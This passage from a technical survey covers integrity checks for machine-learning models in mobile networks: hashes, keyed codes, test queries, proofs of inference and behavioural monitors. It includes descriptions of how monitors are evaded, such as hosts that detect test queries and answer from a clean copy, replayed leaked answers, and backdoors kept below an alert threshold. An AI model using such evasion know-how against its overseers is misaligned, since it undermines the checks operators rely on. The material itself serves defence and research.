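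*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) checks the model with a fixed test input of about 200 tokens (words or parts of words). Before deployment, it runs this input through the model and stores the numbers from the final layer. Later it runs the input again and checks that the numbers match exactly. The method detected over 94 per cent of single bit flips and almost all multiple flips, and added about 1 to 7.7 per cent to the running time. It also detects faults in caches and arithmetic units if they affect the test. The design also includes a way to rebuild damaged weights.

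The overhead is low because one short test adds little to the work of generating a language model's many tokens per answer. But a traffic-steering model does just one short calculation per decision, so testing it before every decision would double the work. Testing it once every 100 decisions would add 1 per cent, but with a decision every 10 ms, an altered model could run for up to a second before the next test.

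Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that longer intervals between checks are acceptable because attacks take time. They cite GPU experiments that needed about 30 hours per memory bank for one effective bit flip. This argument is weaker now that GPUThor has produced thousands of flips per bank.

Checking only the weights also leaves other data unprotected. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) studies bit flips in stored intermediate results shared by several requests to a language model, and proposes an integrity check for them. Models in mobile networks have similar gaps. For example, an 8-bit model needs scale factors to convert its whole numbers into real values, and a check of the weights alone would not detect a change in these factors.

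Some defences make bit flips less useful to an attacker instead of detecting them. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* lists several, including one that moves the weights around in memory so that an attacker's earlier measurements no longer apply. Another stores each weight as a single bit, which raised the average number of flips needed to disable ResNet-20 from 28 to 541. A third physically separates the memory of different processes and uses 7.2 per cent more memory on average. The third seems the most useful for a RIC that hosts outside applications, because it doesn't require changes to their models.

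### Checksums, keyed codes, ECC and hashes

ECC covers everything in memory, but it does not detect tampering by a program that can write to the weights, because the hardware calculates new check bits for every write and the altered weight matches them. RADAR and SANAI can detect such a write, because the program doesn't have the secrets it would need to update their check values reliably.

| Method | Coverage | Extra storage | Delay | Attacker who knows the method |
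|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain checksum | Changes that alter the total | A few bits per group | Small | Can choose changes that cancel out |
| RADAR | Mainly the highest bits of weights | 5.6 KB for ResNet-18, groups of 512 | 1.83% of inference time, simulated | Needs the key and the grouping to evade it reliably |
| SANAI, Design A | All bits of the weights, up to four changes per block | None | No extra clock cycles, simulated | Can escape with five or more suitable changes in a block |
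| ECC on the tested GPUs | All data in GPU memory, but not deliberate writes | 6.25% of memory | Some slowdown | Can cause crashes, and sometimes silent errors |
| Full SHA-256 hash | Every bit of the region it covers | 32 bytes, or a trusted copy for challenges | About 8 ms for ResNet-18 at the FlexRIC rate | Cannot construct a match, but can act between checks |

A full hash gives the strongest evidence about the bits it covers, but only for the moment of the check. RADAR and SANAI give weaker evidence every time the processor fetches the weights from memory. This suggests using both kinds of check for models that make fast decisions. A keyed check on each fetch can limit the damage from a sudden change, while less frequent full hashes find the changes it misses. ECC can also correct most accidental errors at a lower level.

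A small model may not need to be in main memory. With 8-bit weights, the detector in the 2025 FlexRIC prototype would take up only 0.13 MB and might fit permanently in the processor's on-chip memory. The BARE-AI team states that the type of fault behind the GPU attacks does not occur in on-chip memory, so keeping the model there could be simpler than checking it on every inference. Other faults and ordinary writes could still change the weights.

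### Measurements on a base-station accelerator

None of these studies used a base station's accelerator, so an operator can't tell from them how likely an attack is or how well a check would work. The operator would first need to test the accelerator's memory with ECC on. Results for one type of memory don't reliably apply to another. *TFL* (2026) notes that the first successful attack on DDR5, a recent type of main memory, worked on only one of ten modules, while a later attack produced flips reliably. The flips in GPUHammer and GPUThor were all in GDDR6, but many data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory. The operator would also need to know whether any outside application can run code on the same accelerator.

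The next step is to measure how much bit flips harm the network. Image-recognition accuracy is a poor guide to how many flips would make a traffic-steering model congest a cell or a channel-state decoder point a beam in the wrong direction. The tests should flip bits in scale factors and settings as well as weights, and should record dropped connections and lost throughput.

The longest delay matters more than the average. A base station often works in time slots of half a millisecond. If an inference takes 0.2 ms, a 10 per cent overhead adds only 20 microseconds, but an occasional pause of several milliseconds for a correction would make the base station miss several slots. False-alarm rates need to be measured over weeks of real traffic, including busy events and software updates, because tests on a fixed set of images don't show how a monitor responds to such changes.

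Zeroing also needs testing on models of realistic size. In ResNet-18, ten failed groups of 512 contain 5,120 weights, or 0.04 per cent of the model. In a mobile-network model with 10,000 weights, ten such groups would contain more than half the weights. Groups of eight would reduce the number of zeroed weights to 80, and their signatures would take up only about 313 bytes. But ResNet-20 lost nine percentage points of accuracy even with groups of eight.

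Finally, the operator needs to find out whether the accelerator can run such a check. RADAR needs protected on-chip memory and access to the weights as they arrive from main memory. SANAI's hardware checker and BARE-AI's counters have to be built into the chip. An operator can switch on ECC or schedule hash checks on existing equipment, but will usually depend on the accelerator's manufacturer for the other checks.

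## Testing a model from outside, without access to its memory

Hashes, hardware evidence and memory checks all need some access to the machine that runs the model. The operator usually has no such access to the channel-state encoder in a customer's phone. The weights belong to the device vendor, the operator is not allowed to read them, and the phone's secure hardware sends the network no evidence about them. The operator can only supply inputs and examine the outputs, which is called black-box testing.

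### What the network can send, see and compare

In normal operation, the phone measures the base station's reference signals and sends back only the encoder's code. Without the measurement, the base station can't tell whether the code is right.

*Demonstrating Interoperable Channel State Feedback Compression with Machine Learning* describes a Nokia and Qualcomm prototype in which one run of the encoder compresses 3,584 bits into 128. Twenty runs cover the whole channel, so the phone sends 2,560 bits every 10 ms. Each message also carries an ID for the encoder, but a phone with altered weights can send the same ID.

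One possible check compares the decoder's reconstruction with the true measurement. The usual score is the squared generalised cosine similarity (SGCS):

SGCS = |ŵᴴw|² / (‖ŵ‖²‖w‖²)

Here w is the true set of antenna weightings, ŵ is the reconstructed one, and ŵᴴw is their inner product. The score is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. To calculate the score, the network needs the true weightings from the phone or from extra reference signals. *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* says that Release 19 introduced such reports for models that predict the channel, but 3GPP is still discussing how to monitor compression. *Position Paper* (2025) lists the encoder, the decoder and a change in the radio environment as possible causes of a low score.

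A test query removes the radio environment from that list. The network sends a stored measurement as ordinary data, the phone runs its encoder on it, and the network compares the returned code with the expected one. The base station can test its own decoder the same way, using a stored code. Together, the two tests show which half has changed. At the prototype's sizes, 300 queries take 134 kB of downlink data and 4.8 kB of uplink data. The phone would need a test function, either from its vendor or from a standard. Release 20 work on two-sided compression continues through 2027, so 3GPP still has time to standardize one.

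### Who holds the reference answers

*Toward AI-Native 6G Air Interface* (2026) describes how the network and the phone share responsibility for a model in the phone. The network starts the monitoring and decides whether to use the model, while the phone manages the model and reports whether it is available. The network can therefore stop using a suspect encoder, but it can't inspect or repair the weights.

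| Party | What it holds | What it can contribute to a test |
|---|---|---|
| Device vendor | The approved encoder | Choose sensitive inputs and calculate the exact answers |
| Base-station vendor | The decoder and the training pairs | Supply some inputs with known answers |
| Operator | Control over the phone's reports | Send the queries and compare the answers |

The prototype's training data contained hundreds of thousands of pairs, which can also serve as reference answers until the device vendor updates the encoder. The pairs would not serve this purpose if the companies trained in the opposite order, because the device vendor's encoder would then only approximate the codes in the data set.

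*A Tale of Two Mobile Generations* (2025) lists three ways for vendors to cooperate that are under consideration for Release 20: a fully specified reference model, an exchange of encoder parameters, and an exchange of data sets. None guarantees exact reference answers, because a device vendor may use the shared material to train a different encoder. The most reliable source of reference answers is a signed set of queries and answers that the device vendor supplies with each encoder release.

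### Choosing inputs that reveal small changes

Most inputs are poor test queries because a small change to the model doesn't affect its decision on them. Suppose a model moves a phone to another cell when w × d is more than 3, where d is the difference in signal strength in decibels and w is a weight of 1. An attacker changes w to 1.02. If d is 10, w × d rises from 10 to 10.2, and the model moves the phone as before. If d is 2.95, w × d rises from 2.95 to 3.009, and the model now moves a phone it would have left in place. The second query reveals the change because it is close to the threshold.

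The prototype's encoder has similar thresholds because it produces 64 numbers and rounds each to one of four levels. A sensitive measurement would put many of these numbers close to a boundary between two levels, so that a small change in the weights alters several bits of the code.

He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, developed a general way to find such inputs, called sensitive samples. They start with an ordinary input x and adjust it in small steps to increase

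S = ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²

where f is the model's output and W its weights. S is large when a tiny change in the weights causes a large change in the output. The adjusted input has to stay close to the original so that it still looks ordinary.

One sensitive sample can't cover every weight. If an artificial neuron outputs zero for a given input, changing the weights that carry its output to the next layer has no effect. He and colleagues therefore select a set of samples that together activate as many neurons as possible.

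In tests on a face-recognition model with a backdoor, the method detected the altered model 94.1 per cent of the time with one query and 99.8 per cent with two, even though the tester saw only the name the model chose and did not know the trigger. Inserting the backdoor had also changed the model's answers to sensitive inputs that did not contain the trigger. When the tester could see the model's top three answers, one query was always enough. A channel-state code contains 128 bits, so it may also reveal more than a single label does.

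*TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compared several ways to choose queries, which it calls markers. A backdoor in a small model that recognises handwritten digits changed about 5 per cent of the model's answers to ordinary test images, but about 45 per cent of its answers to random patterns of black and white pixels. This is probably because an attacker who wants to preserve accuracy has little reason to preserve the answers to meaningless images. Across the other changes tested, markers close to the model's decision boundaries performed best on average.

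The method can miss very small changes to a model. When Le Merrer and Trédan set only the smallest weights to zero, accuracy on the 10,000 test images did not measurably fall. A slightly larger change lowered accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, but a set of 100 markers still did not detect it.

The vendor can add a fragile watermark to the model instead of searching for sensitive inputs. Before approval, it trains the model to give particular answers to secret inputs, and makes those answers likely to change if the weights are later altered. Ordinary watermarks, by contrast, are meant to survive changes and prove ownership. *Security and Real-time FPGA integration for Learned Image Compression* (2025) divides watermarks into those a tester reads in the weights and those that appear in the outputs. Only output watermarks work for a phone whose weights the operator can't read. The vendor would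 have to add the watermark before signing the encoder and confirm that it doesn't reduce compression quality.

### The chance of detecting an altered model

Let p be the share of queries whose answer changes when someone alters the model. One query misses the alteration with probability 1 − p. If the queries are independent, n of them all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one reveals it is:

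P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each random query has a 1 per cent chance of exposing a change to the model, 300 queries have about a 95 per cent chance of detecting it, and about 460 have a 99 per cent chance. If a backdoor changes only one answer in a million, 300 random queries have a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it, and reaching 95 per cent would take about three million. Fewer queries are needed if they are chosen to be more likely to expose the change. If each has a 50 per cent chance, seven queries have a more than 99 per cent chance of detecting it.

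Queries are independent if a miss on one doesn't change the chance of a miss on the next. Queries that are too similar are not independent. For example, if an altered encoder gives wrong codes only for phones in fast-moving trains, and all 300 test measurements come from people walking, every query will miss the alteration. With 300 copies of one query, the chance of detection is 1 per cent instead of 95.

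Well-chosen queries can also detect changes more often than the formula predicts. He and colleagues converted a model's weights from 32 to 8 bits, and a single query detected the change 50.3 per cent of the time. For two independent queries the formula gives 75.3 per cent, but the measured rate was 84.7 per cent, probably because the second query covered neurons that the first had missed.

As with hash challenges, the network should send the queries at unpredictable times.

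### Newer methods and phones that recognise a test

Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, compared five methods on image-recognition models, including a later version of sensitive samples (SSF) and two methods from 2024 and 2025 (MiSentry and SDBF). They altered each model in 30 ways, such as adding backdoors, flipping bits and removing small weights. The table gives the average share of answers that changed. The last two columns apply the formula above to these averages.

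| Queries | Answers that change | Queries for 99% detection | The same, if the host filters out tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDBF | 49.4% | 7 | More than 200,000 |
| IBSF | 45.8% | 8 | About 28,000 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 14 | About 1,200 |
| MiSentry | 20.8% | 20 | About 760 |
| SSF | 13.0% | 34 | About 44,000 |
| Ordinary inputs | 7.1% | 63 | 64 |

An alteration that changes fewer answers than average needs more queries than the table suggests, and none of the models was a channel-state encoder.

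The last column covers a dishonest host that recognises test queries and answers them from a clean copy of the model, but answers everyone else from the altered one. A host that knew the tester's method recognised between 96 and 100 per cent of the special queries and wrongly flagged at most about 5 per cent of ordinary inputs. The features that make a query sensitive also make it look unusual. When Hoque and colleagues designed queries that were harder to recognise, the share of changed answers fell to 7.2 per cent, almost the same as for ordinary inputs. The special queries still worked better than ordinary inputs only in a few cases where the host had prepared for a different method.

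For a phone, this favours ordinary measurements, since sending 64 of them takes few resources and a host can hardly distinguish them from real use. But a test command reveals the test whatever measurement it contains, so software that controls the modem could run the approved encoder for test commands and the altered one for real reports. Test queries would still detect a memory fault, a damaged update or an attacker who can change the weights but not the software around them.

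The base station can't hide the test in its reference signals either. The radio channel changes them on the way, so the base station does not know exactly what the encoder receives.

It may be better to audit real reports after the phone has sent them. The phone would keep its recent measurements, which take up about 9 MB per ten seconds in the prototype. The base station would pick a past report at random and ask for the measurement behind it. Someone with the approved encoder, most likely the device vendor, would then calculate the correct code. If the phone's encoder had been altered, it would already have produced the code in the report, so switching to a clean copy when the request arrived would be too late.

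In this design, the code is 28 times shorter than the measurement, so many measurements produce the same code, and software in control of the phone could submit a false measurement that matches it. Where uplink and downlink use the same frequency, the base station can check the submitted measurement against its own measurement of the phone's signal. Channel measurements also contain some information about the phone's surroundings, which is a reason to limit what the operator passes to the vendor.

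### Rounding differences and leaked queries

He et al. and Le Merrer and Trédan report no false alarms because they assume that an unaltered model always gives the same answer. This may not hold across different chips, which can add the same numbers in a different order and so round to a different result. With three significant digits, for example, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum is rounded down, but adding 0.8 once gives 101.

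Sensitive queries make this worse because they are chosen to be close to a threshold. If rounding changes one answer in 1,000, a set of 300 queries has a 26 per cent chance of at least one false mismatch. The operator could raise an alarm only after three mismatches, which would reduce the chance of a false alarm to 0.4 per cent. But the chance of detecting an alteration with p = 0.01 would also fall, from 95 to 58 per cent. It is better to calculate the reference answers on the same chip with the same software, and to discard queries whose answers vary.

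A legitimate update also causes mismatches. He et al. acknowledge that their method can't distinguish an update from tampering, so the vendor has to issue new reference answers with every encoder release.

Leaked queries are a serious problem for phones because millions of phones may run the same encoder. If the owner of one phone extracts 300 queries and their answers, an altered phone can store the answers in 4.8 kB and return them without running the approved encoder. If half the queries leak, p, the chance that a single query detects the alteration, falls by half for a phone that has the list, and the chance of detection with 300 queries drops from 95 to 78 per cent.

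Using each query only once would prevent this, but a pool of 300,000 pairs would last only 1,000 tests of 300 queries each. An operator with a million phones would have to reuse queries or continually get new answers from the vendor. Selecting queries at random from a large pool, and replacing them regularly, seems a reasonable compromise.

### Proofs that a particular model produced an output

A cryptographic proof of inference accompanies the answer that the phone actually uses, so there is no separate test to recognise. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, review the main designs. Applied to the encoder, a proof would work as follows:

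1. The device vendor publishes a commitment to the approved weights. Like a hash, this is a short value that fixes the weights without disclosing them, but it also allows proofs about them.
2. The phone runs the encoder and keeps all the intermediate results.
3. The phone expresses the calculation as equations between whole numbers and computes a proof that its results satisfy all of them.
4. The base station checks the proof against the commitment and the code.

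The equations use arithmetic modulo a prime number, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Many designs use the sumcheck protocol for matrix multiplications, which make up most of a neural network. The protocol checks a claimed sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, so about a million terms take 20 rounds. The verifier picks a random number in each round, and a prover with a false total is almost certain to fail. For functions that are hard to write as equations, the prover shows that each input-output pair it used appears in an agreed table.

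A zero-knowledge proof also hides the weights, which suits a vendor that will not disclose its encoder. A clean copy of the encoder no longer helps an attacker, because a proof from that copy is valid only for the copy's own encoded output. However, the proof doesn't show that the phone measured the channel honestly, or that the approved encoder has no backdoor.

The main obstacle is the time it takes to compute a proof. The table compares published times with the intervals between channel reports, which are 10 ms in the prototype and typically 40 to 160 ms in 5G networks. Xia and colleagues report the first and last results. The second comes from *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, and the third from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

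| Model | Weights | Time for one proof | Reports in that time, every 10 ms | Reports in that time, every 160 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 21.8 s | 2,180 | 136 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 450 s | 45,000 | 2,800 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 388 s | 39,000 | 2,400 |
| 13-billion-weight language model | 13 billion | 803 s | 80,000 | 5,000 |

The hardware, input lengths and proof designs differ, so these times don't show how proving time grows with model size. Newer systems that prove a whole generated text at once take 0.3 to 0.9 seconds per token for small language models. Xia and colleagues also list a company's claim of 0.019 seconds per token for a model with 31 billion weights, but that figure comes from an unreviewed blog post and was measured on a data-centre GPU.

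A channel-state encoder is much smaller than any of these models, and there appears to be no published proving time for one. If proving time fell in proportion to the number of weights, the GPT-2 result would imply about 0.18 seconds for an encoder with a million weights. That is the time to prove one run on a server processor, while the prototype's phone makes 20 runs every 10 ms.

The proofs are also large. *NanoZK* (2026) reports about 6.9 kB for each layer of a model, while the prototype's entire channel report is 320 bytes. Attaching a proof to each report would add many times more data than compression saves.

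Rounding is also a problem here. Song points out that most proof systems prove a whole-number version of a model, while the real one usually runs in floating-point arithmetic. If the two give different results, an honest provider can't produce a valid proof. A phone would avoid this if its encoder used exactly the same whole-number arithmetic as the proof.

Song's own design accepts rounding errors and checks only k randomly chosen parts of the calculation. If a share σ of the calculation is wrong, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ, the same formula as for test queries. The default threshold for σ is 0.5, so the design doesn't guarantee catching errors that affect less than half of the calculation. This may be enough to catch a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but not an attacker who edits a few weights.

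Other lightweight methods have the same limitation. The protocol in the table's third source commits to all of Llama-2-7B's intermediate results in 5.8 ms, and the client checks a sample of them in about 12 ms. Its proof is about 3.4 MB, more than 10,000 times the size of a channel report. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls such methods statistical proofs and describes their guarantees as strong when a provider substitutes a different model. Small edits to the right model are therefore largely not covered.

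*Beyond Training* (2026), which rates methods for overseeing AI systems in use, puts zero-knowledge proofs of inference in the category "Requires R&D". It found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them.

For phones, occasional audits are more realistic than a proof for every report. The base station could pick one past report a day, and the phone could compute the proof while charging. If an alteration changed every code, the phone would be unable to produce a valid proof at the first audit, so the alteration would be detected, though up to a day late. If it changed only 1 per cent of the codes, a 95 per cent chance of detection would take about 300 audits, or most of a year.

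## Telling tampering from ordinary drift by watching behaviour

Test queries and proofs check a model from time to time, but an operator can also monitor how the model behaves in normal operation. This monitoring detects both tampering and drift, so an alarm alone rarely shows which one caused it. Few networks have such monitoring yet, and *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) notes that most RIC implementations don't monitor how applications behave while they run.

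### Activations, outputs, actions and network performance

A monitor can watch the traffic-steering xApp's activations, output and actions, and the network performance that follows. Activations are the numbers that the model's layers pass to each other, and the output is the final layer's score for each cell. The action is the command to move a phone, which can differ from the output if other software filters it. Network performance includes throughput, dropped connections and the load on each cell.

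An alarm on any of these signals needs a threshold. The usual method is to record the signal while the network is healthy and set the threshold so that only a small share of the values lie beyond it. If 5 per cent of the healthy values lie beyond it, about 5 per cent of later checks will raise a false alarm, as long as conditions stay the same. Stricter thresholds need longer records. One check a minute gives about 10,000 values a week. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, only one of those values lies beyond the threshold, which is too few to place it reliably.

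| Signal | Possible alarm for the steering xApp | Harmless or unrelated causes |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | A layer's average leaves its healthy range | Unusual but genuine traffic |
| Outputs | The two best cells' scores are close far more often than usual | New buildings, a new cell |
| Actions | More than 40% of the moves in ten minutes go to one cell | A concert, a failed neighbouring cell |
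| Network performance | Dropped connections exceed the healthy level for that hour of the week | Broken equipment, other applications |

Activations provide the most information about the model itself, but reading them requires access to its memory. Network performance can be measured without that access, but everything else in the network also affects it.

Accuracy would be a more direct signal, but measuring it requires knowing the right answers. After the xApp moves a phone, nobody can measure the throughput the phone would have had in its old cell. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) notes that a drifting model gives no error signal of its own, and presents a detector that works without correct answers and raises an alarm when the model seems to need retraining.

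### Detecting a fall in a receiver's performance

Radio receivers make this easier because a conventional algorithm can do the same job and serve as a comparison. *VERITAS* (Soltani, Löhning and Chowdhury, 2025) monitors DeepRx, a neural network with 672,000 parameters that turns received radio signals into bits. In simulations, DeepRx usually made fewer errors than a conventional receiver but did worse in some conditions missing from its training data. For example, after training on transmitters moving at 0 to 2 metres per second, it made more errors than the conventional receiver at 4 metres per second and above.

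VERITAS has five steps:

1. A monitor, which is a second neural network, reads the pilots (known reference signals) from 30 ms of radio traffic and reduces them to 256 numbers.
2. It compares these numbers with clusters formed by the training data. Each cluster's radius takes in 95 per cent of its training examples.
3. If the numbers don't fit any cluster, the system starts the conventional receiver alongside DeepRx.
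4. A comparator counts the bits about which each receiver is unsure, meaning that it gives them a probability between 10 and 90 per cent of being a 1.
5. If DeepRx is unsure about more bits, it is probably making more errors, and the system retrains it.

The comparator doesn't need a record of the bits the phone sent. In one test of 4.5 million bits, DeepRx's output was uncertain for 680,000 and the conventional receiver's for 6,000. Using 10 ms of traffic at a time, the comparator correctly identified whether retraining was needed in 86 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the type of change. Most of its mistakes came when the two receivers performed almost equally well.

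The monitor's results show the trade-off in setting a threshold. The monitor checks each new input against the K nearest training examples, any one of which is enough for it to accept the input, so a larger K produces fewer alarms. The table gives the results for delay spread, which measures how far apart in time a signal's echoes arrive. The training data had delay spreads of 10 to 80 nanoseconds.

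| Result | K = 5 | K = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in familiar conditions | 19–20% | 4–6% |
| Detection of a 200 ns spread | 61% | 38% |
| Detection of a 400 ns spread | 78% | 60% |

The paper's abstract gives a detection rate of 78 per cent for changes in delay spread, which matches the best result for such changes but comes with false alarms on about a fifth of familiar inputs. The monitor did much better with changes in speed and radio channel type, detecting at least 97 per cent of those that harmed DeepRx, with false alarm rates of about 3 to 5 per cent at K = 15. If it checks every 30 ms of traffic, even a 3 per cent rate means one false alarm a second. VERITAS can tolerate this because a false alarm only starts a comparison that takes little computation.

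Soltani and colleagues changed the simulated radio conditions but never the weights, and both stages could miss an altered receiver. Because the monitor examines the radio channel, it would detect nothing unusual if an attacker changed DeepRx's weights while radio conditions were normal, so the comparison would never start. An operator could close this gap by running the comparison all the time. By the team's count, this would add less than 1 per cent to the monitor's arithmetic operations.

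However, the comparator measures how unsure each receiver is of its bits, not how many it gets wrong. An altered receiver that confidently reported every 0 as a 1 could therefore pass as the better of the two. In a working network, the error-detecting code on each block of data would expose it.

When the comparator finds that DeepRx is worse, the result looks the same whether the cause is a faster train, a damaged weight or an attack. VERITAS responds to all three by retraining. *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026) describes similar mechanisms in the standards. Under 3GPP TS 28.105, a fall in performance can trigger retraining automatically, and in O-RAN, the non-real-time RIC decides when to retrain an xApp's model. After tampering, retraining would overwrite the altered weights, which are the evidence, and leave the attacker's access in place. A hash check should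 therefore come before any automatic retraining.

### Checking the decisions of a slicing agent

For many network decisions, no conventional algorithm gives a comparable answer. *On AI Verification in Open RAN* (Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding verification modules at several points in the O-RAN workflow. Slow modules would run in the SMO or the O-Cloud and follow trends across many models, while fast ones would run beside the xApps on the near-real-time RIC.

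The example xApp divides a cell's capacity among three slices, which are shares of the network reserved for mobile broadband, connected machines and traffic that needs short delays. Every 250 ms, it sets each slice's capacity and the method for scheduling its users. The verifier is a second xApp that uses decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no rules. It predicts which slice a user belongs to from the user's bit rate, packet count and queue of waiting data. The operator already knows the correct slice, so a wrong prediction suggests that the user is not getting the treatment typical of that slice.

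The verifier was correct for 82 per cent of samples with an agent that optimises for high throughput and 91 per cent with one that optimises for short queues. The data came from a network emulator, and the team added synthetic samples for the first agent because there were too few real ones. The team took the high accuracy as a sign that the agents behave consistently. They did not alter either agent's weights, so the results don't show how far accuracy would fall after tampering.

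Because 18 per cent of guesses are normally wrong, a single wrong guess means little, and the operator would have to count wrong guesses over a period. With one guess per decision, a minute contains 240 guesses, of which about 43 are normally wrong. If the errors were independent, the threshold could be 62, which would be exceeded in only about one minute in 1,000. But one unusual user can cause a run of wrong guesses, so the operator would have to set the threshold from recorded traffic.

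### An audit xApp that reads activations

A model can also make the right decision for the wrong reason, which checking its decisions would miss. Jiang, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Can We Trust AI in 6G?*, propose a separate audit xApp that searches another xApp's activations for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to a concept. One such concept is the A3 event, the 3GPP condition that a neighbouring cell's signal is stronger than the current cell's by a set margin.

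Before deployment, the operator finds the features that become active when the A3 condition holds, then removes them to confirm that the model's decisions depend on them. During operation, the audit xApp uses the measurements to check whether the condition holds, and also checks whether the features are active. It flags a decision as a shortcut if the condition holds but the features are inactive, and as a routing failure if the features are active but the decision contradicts them. In monitoring mode, it raises an alert when the share of flagged decisions in a sliding window exceeds a tolerance set by the operator. It can also block individual decisions.

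The team tested the first part on a small language model that answers questions about recorded 4G signalling. Removing 58 handover features cut its accuracy on handover tasks from 96 per cent to zero and on other tasks by 8.5 percentage points. Removing 58 randomly chosen features changed accuracy by less than 2 points. This is good evidence that the handover features matter to the model's decisions. But the team has not tested the audit on weights altered by an attacker or in a live network, or measured how often it would flag sound decisions, so an operator has no basis for choosing the tolerance.

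Jiang and colleagues expect the audit to flag a manipulated model because manipulation changes its internal features. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows the baseline could keep the right features active while the model's decisions depend on something else. A rare backdoor could also stay below the tolerance. If its trigger occurs in one decision in 1,000 and the tolerance is 5 per cent, the backdoor alone will not set off the alert.

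The method works only for language models, so it can't audit the slicing agent or a typical traffic-steering model. The layer statistics that BARE-AI uses suit smaller neural networks better, but their false-alarm rate was about 3 to 4 per cent.

### Whether the measurements are honest

Behavioural monitors rely on measurements from the network. *Closing the Visibility Gap* points out that anomaly detectors depend on the integrity of the data they receive, so it checks the settings of the radio units that produce much of that data, including which measurements a unit reports and where it sends them.

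The framework puts the configuration files in a hash tree, and a TPM signs the root. For about 50 files, the whole cycle took 200 ms, including 139 ms for signing and 60 ms for verification. When the team altered some of the files, the root no longer matched. They used a simulated radio unit and a software TPM, and the evidence did not include any model's weights.

A configuration check can't detect drift or a bad decision. It can help with diagnosis by showing that somebody changed a radio unit's settings shortly before a model began to misbehave. A unit with approved settings can still send false measurements if its hardware is faulty.

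### Sudden changes without an attacker

One simple rule distinguishes tampering from drift by how quickly behaviour changes. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, treats poisoned data and drift as separate risks. According to CPO Magazine, the guidance advises that drift lowers accuracy slowly, while poisoning causes sharp spikes. *Securing AI Data Across The Lifecycle* summarises the guidance more cautiously, saying that gradual shifts typically indicate drift and abrupt ones can signal poisoning.

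In mobile networks, an abrupt change is an unreliable sign of tampering because operators make abrupt changes themselves. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *RANPilot*, added a cell to a working 5G test network. Immediately, a model that predicts users' quality of experience began to miss sharp changes in throughput, and videos stalled. An anomaly detector mistook ordinary interference from the new cell for malicious activity. The prediction errors were concentrated in the 8 per cent of traffic that differed greatly from the training data. Retraining on new data took 29 minutes for the prediction model and 20 minutes for the anomaly detector.

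Yu and colleagues propose preparing the models before each upgrade with data from an emulator of the planned network. This reduced the time the models performed poorly by 85 to 94 per cent. It also leads to fewer alarms that could hide an attack.

Tampering can also be mistaken for drift, because an attacker can change weights a little at a time. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of networks of connected devices, found that a common drift detector sometimes raised alarms during poisoning attacks, but these were a small share of all its alarms. It concludes that detected drift is not proof of an attack.

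### Four checks to separate the causes

Further checks can narrow down the cause of an alarm. The cheapest come first:

1. **Compare the hash.** The operator hashes the running model's weights, code and settings and compares the result with the reference.
2. **Replay recorded inputs.** The operator runs the inputs from the period of the fault through a trusted copy of the model on another machine and compares its decisions with the recorded ones.
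3. **Compare neighbouring sites.** The operator looks for the same fault at other sites that run the same version.
4. **Check the input data.** The operator compares the model's measurements with an independent source and with the training data.

Replay has two advantages over deliberate test queries. If a backdoor's trigger caused the fault, the recorded inputs contain that trigger, even though nobody knows what it is. It is also too late for the attacker to switch to a clean copy, as with audits of a phone's past reports.

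The recording has to include everything that influenced the decision, such as earlier measurements stored in the model's memory and any random numbers it used. Otherwise the trusted copy's output may differ for harmless reasons. The safest place to record the inputs and commands is the base station's end of the E2 interface, where an attacker who controls only the RIC can't rewrite them. An xApp that receives 1 kB of measurements every 10 ms produces about 8.6 GB of recordings a day, so an operator might keep a few days' worth.

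Suppose that cell 12 usually receives 20 per cent of the phones that the traffic-steering xApp moves, but one evening its share rises to 45 per cent and its throughput halves. The operator replays 10,000 recorded decisions. The table shows the main combinations of results.

| Hash | Replay | Other sites | Measurements | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches no approved version | About 2,500 decisions differ | Normal | Correct | Tampering or a memory fault |
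| Matches no approved version | No real difference | Normal | Any result | An alteration that did not cause this fault |
| Matches a newer approved version | Agrees with the newer version | Same fault wherever it runs | Correct | A bad update and a forgotten reference |
| Matches the reference | About 2,500 decisions differ | Normal | Correct | An alteration that the hash missed |
| Matches the reference | No real difference | Normal | Cell 12 reports 30% load, but traffic counters show 90% | Deceptive inputs or a faulty counter |
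| Matches the reference | No real difference | Same fault near the new stadium | Correct, but unlike the training data | Drift |
| Matches the reference | No real difference | Same fault at every site | Correct, and like the training data | A fault in the approved model, perhaps from poisoned training data |

For the case in the first row, comparing the altered weights with the approved ones can help tell an accident from an attack. One flipped bit suggests a memory fault, though an attacker could have caused it. Thousands of changed weights in the final layer suggest that somebody rewrote them.

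The second row calls for two investigations, one into the congestion and one into the alteration. The altered model would have made the same decisions on these inputs as the approved one, so something else congested the cell. The alteration is still serious because it may contain a backdoor whose trigger has not yet occurred.

The fourth row, where the hash matches but the decisions differ from those of the approved model, is the strongest argument for replay. The hash may have covered only the xApp's code, or the copy of the model in main memory but not the one in the accelerator. The xApp may have hashed a clean copy instead of the one in use, or other software may have changed its commands on the way to the base station.

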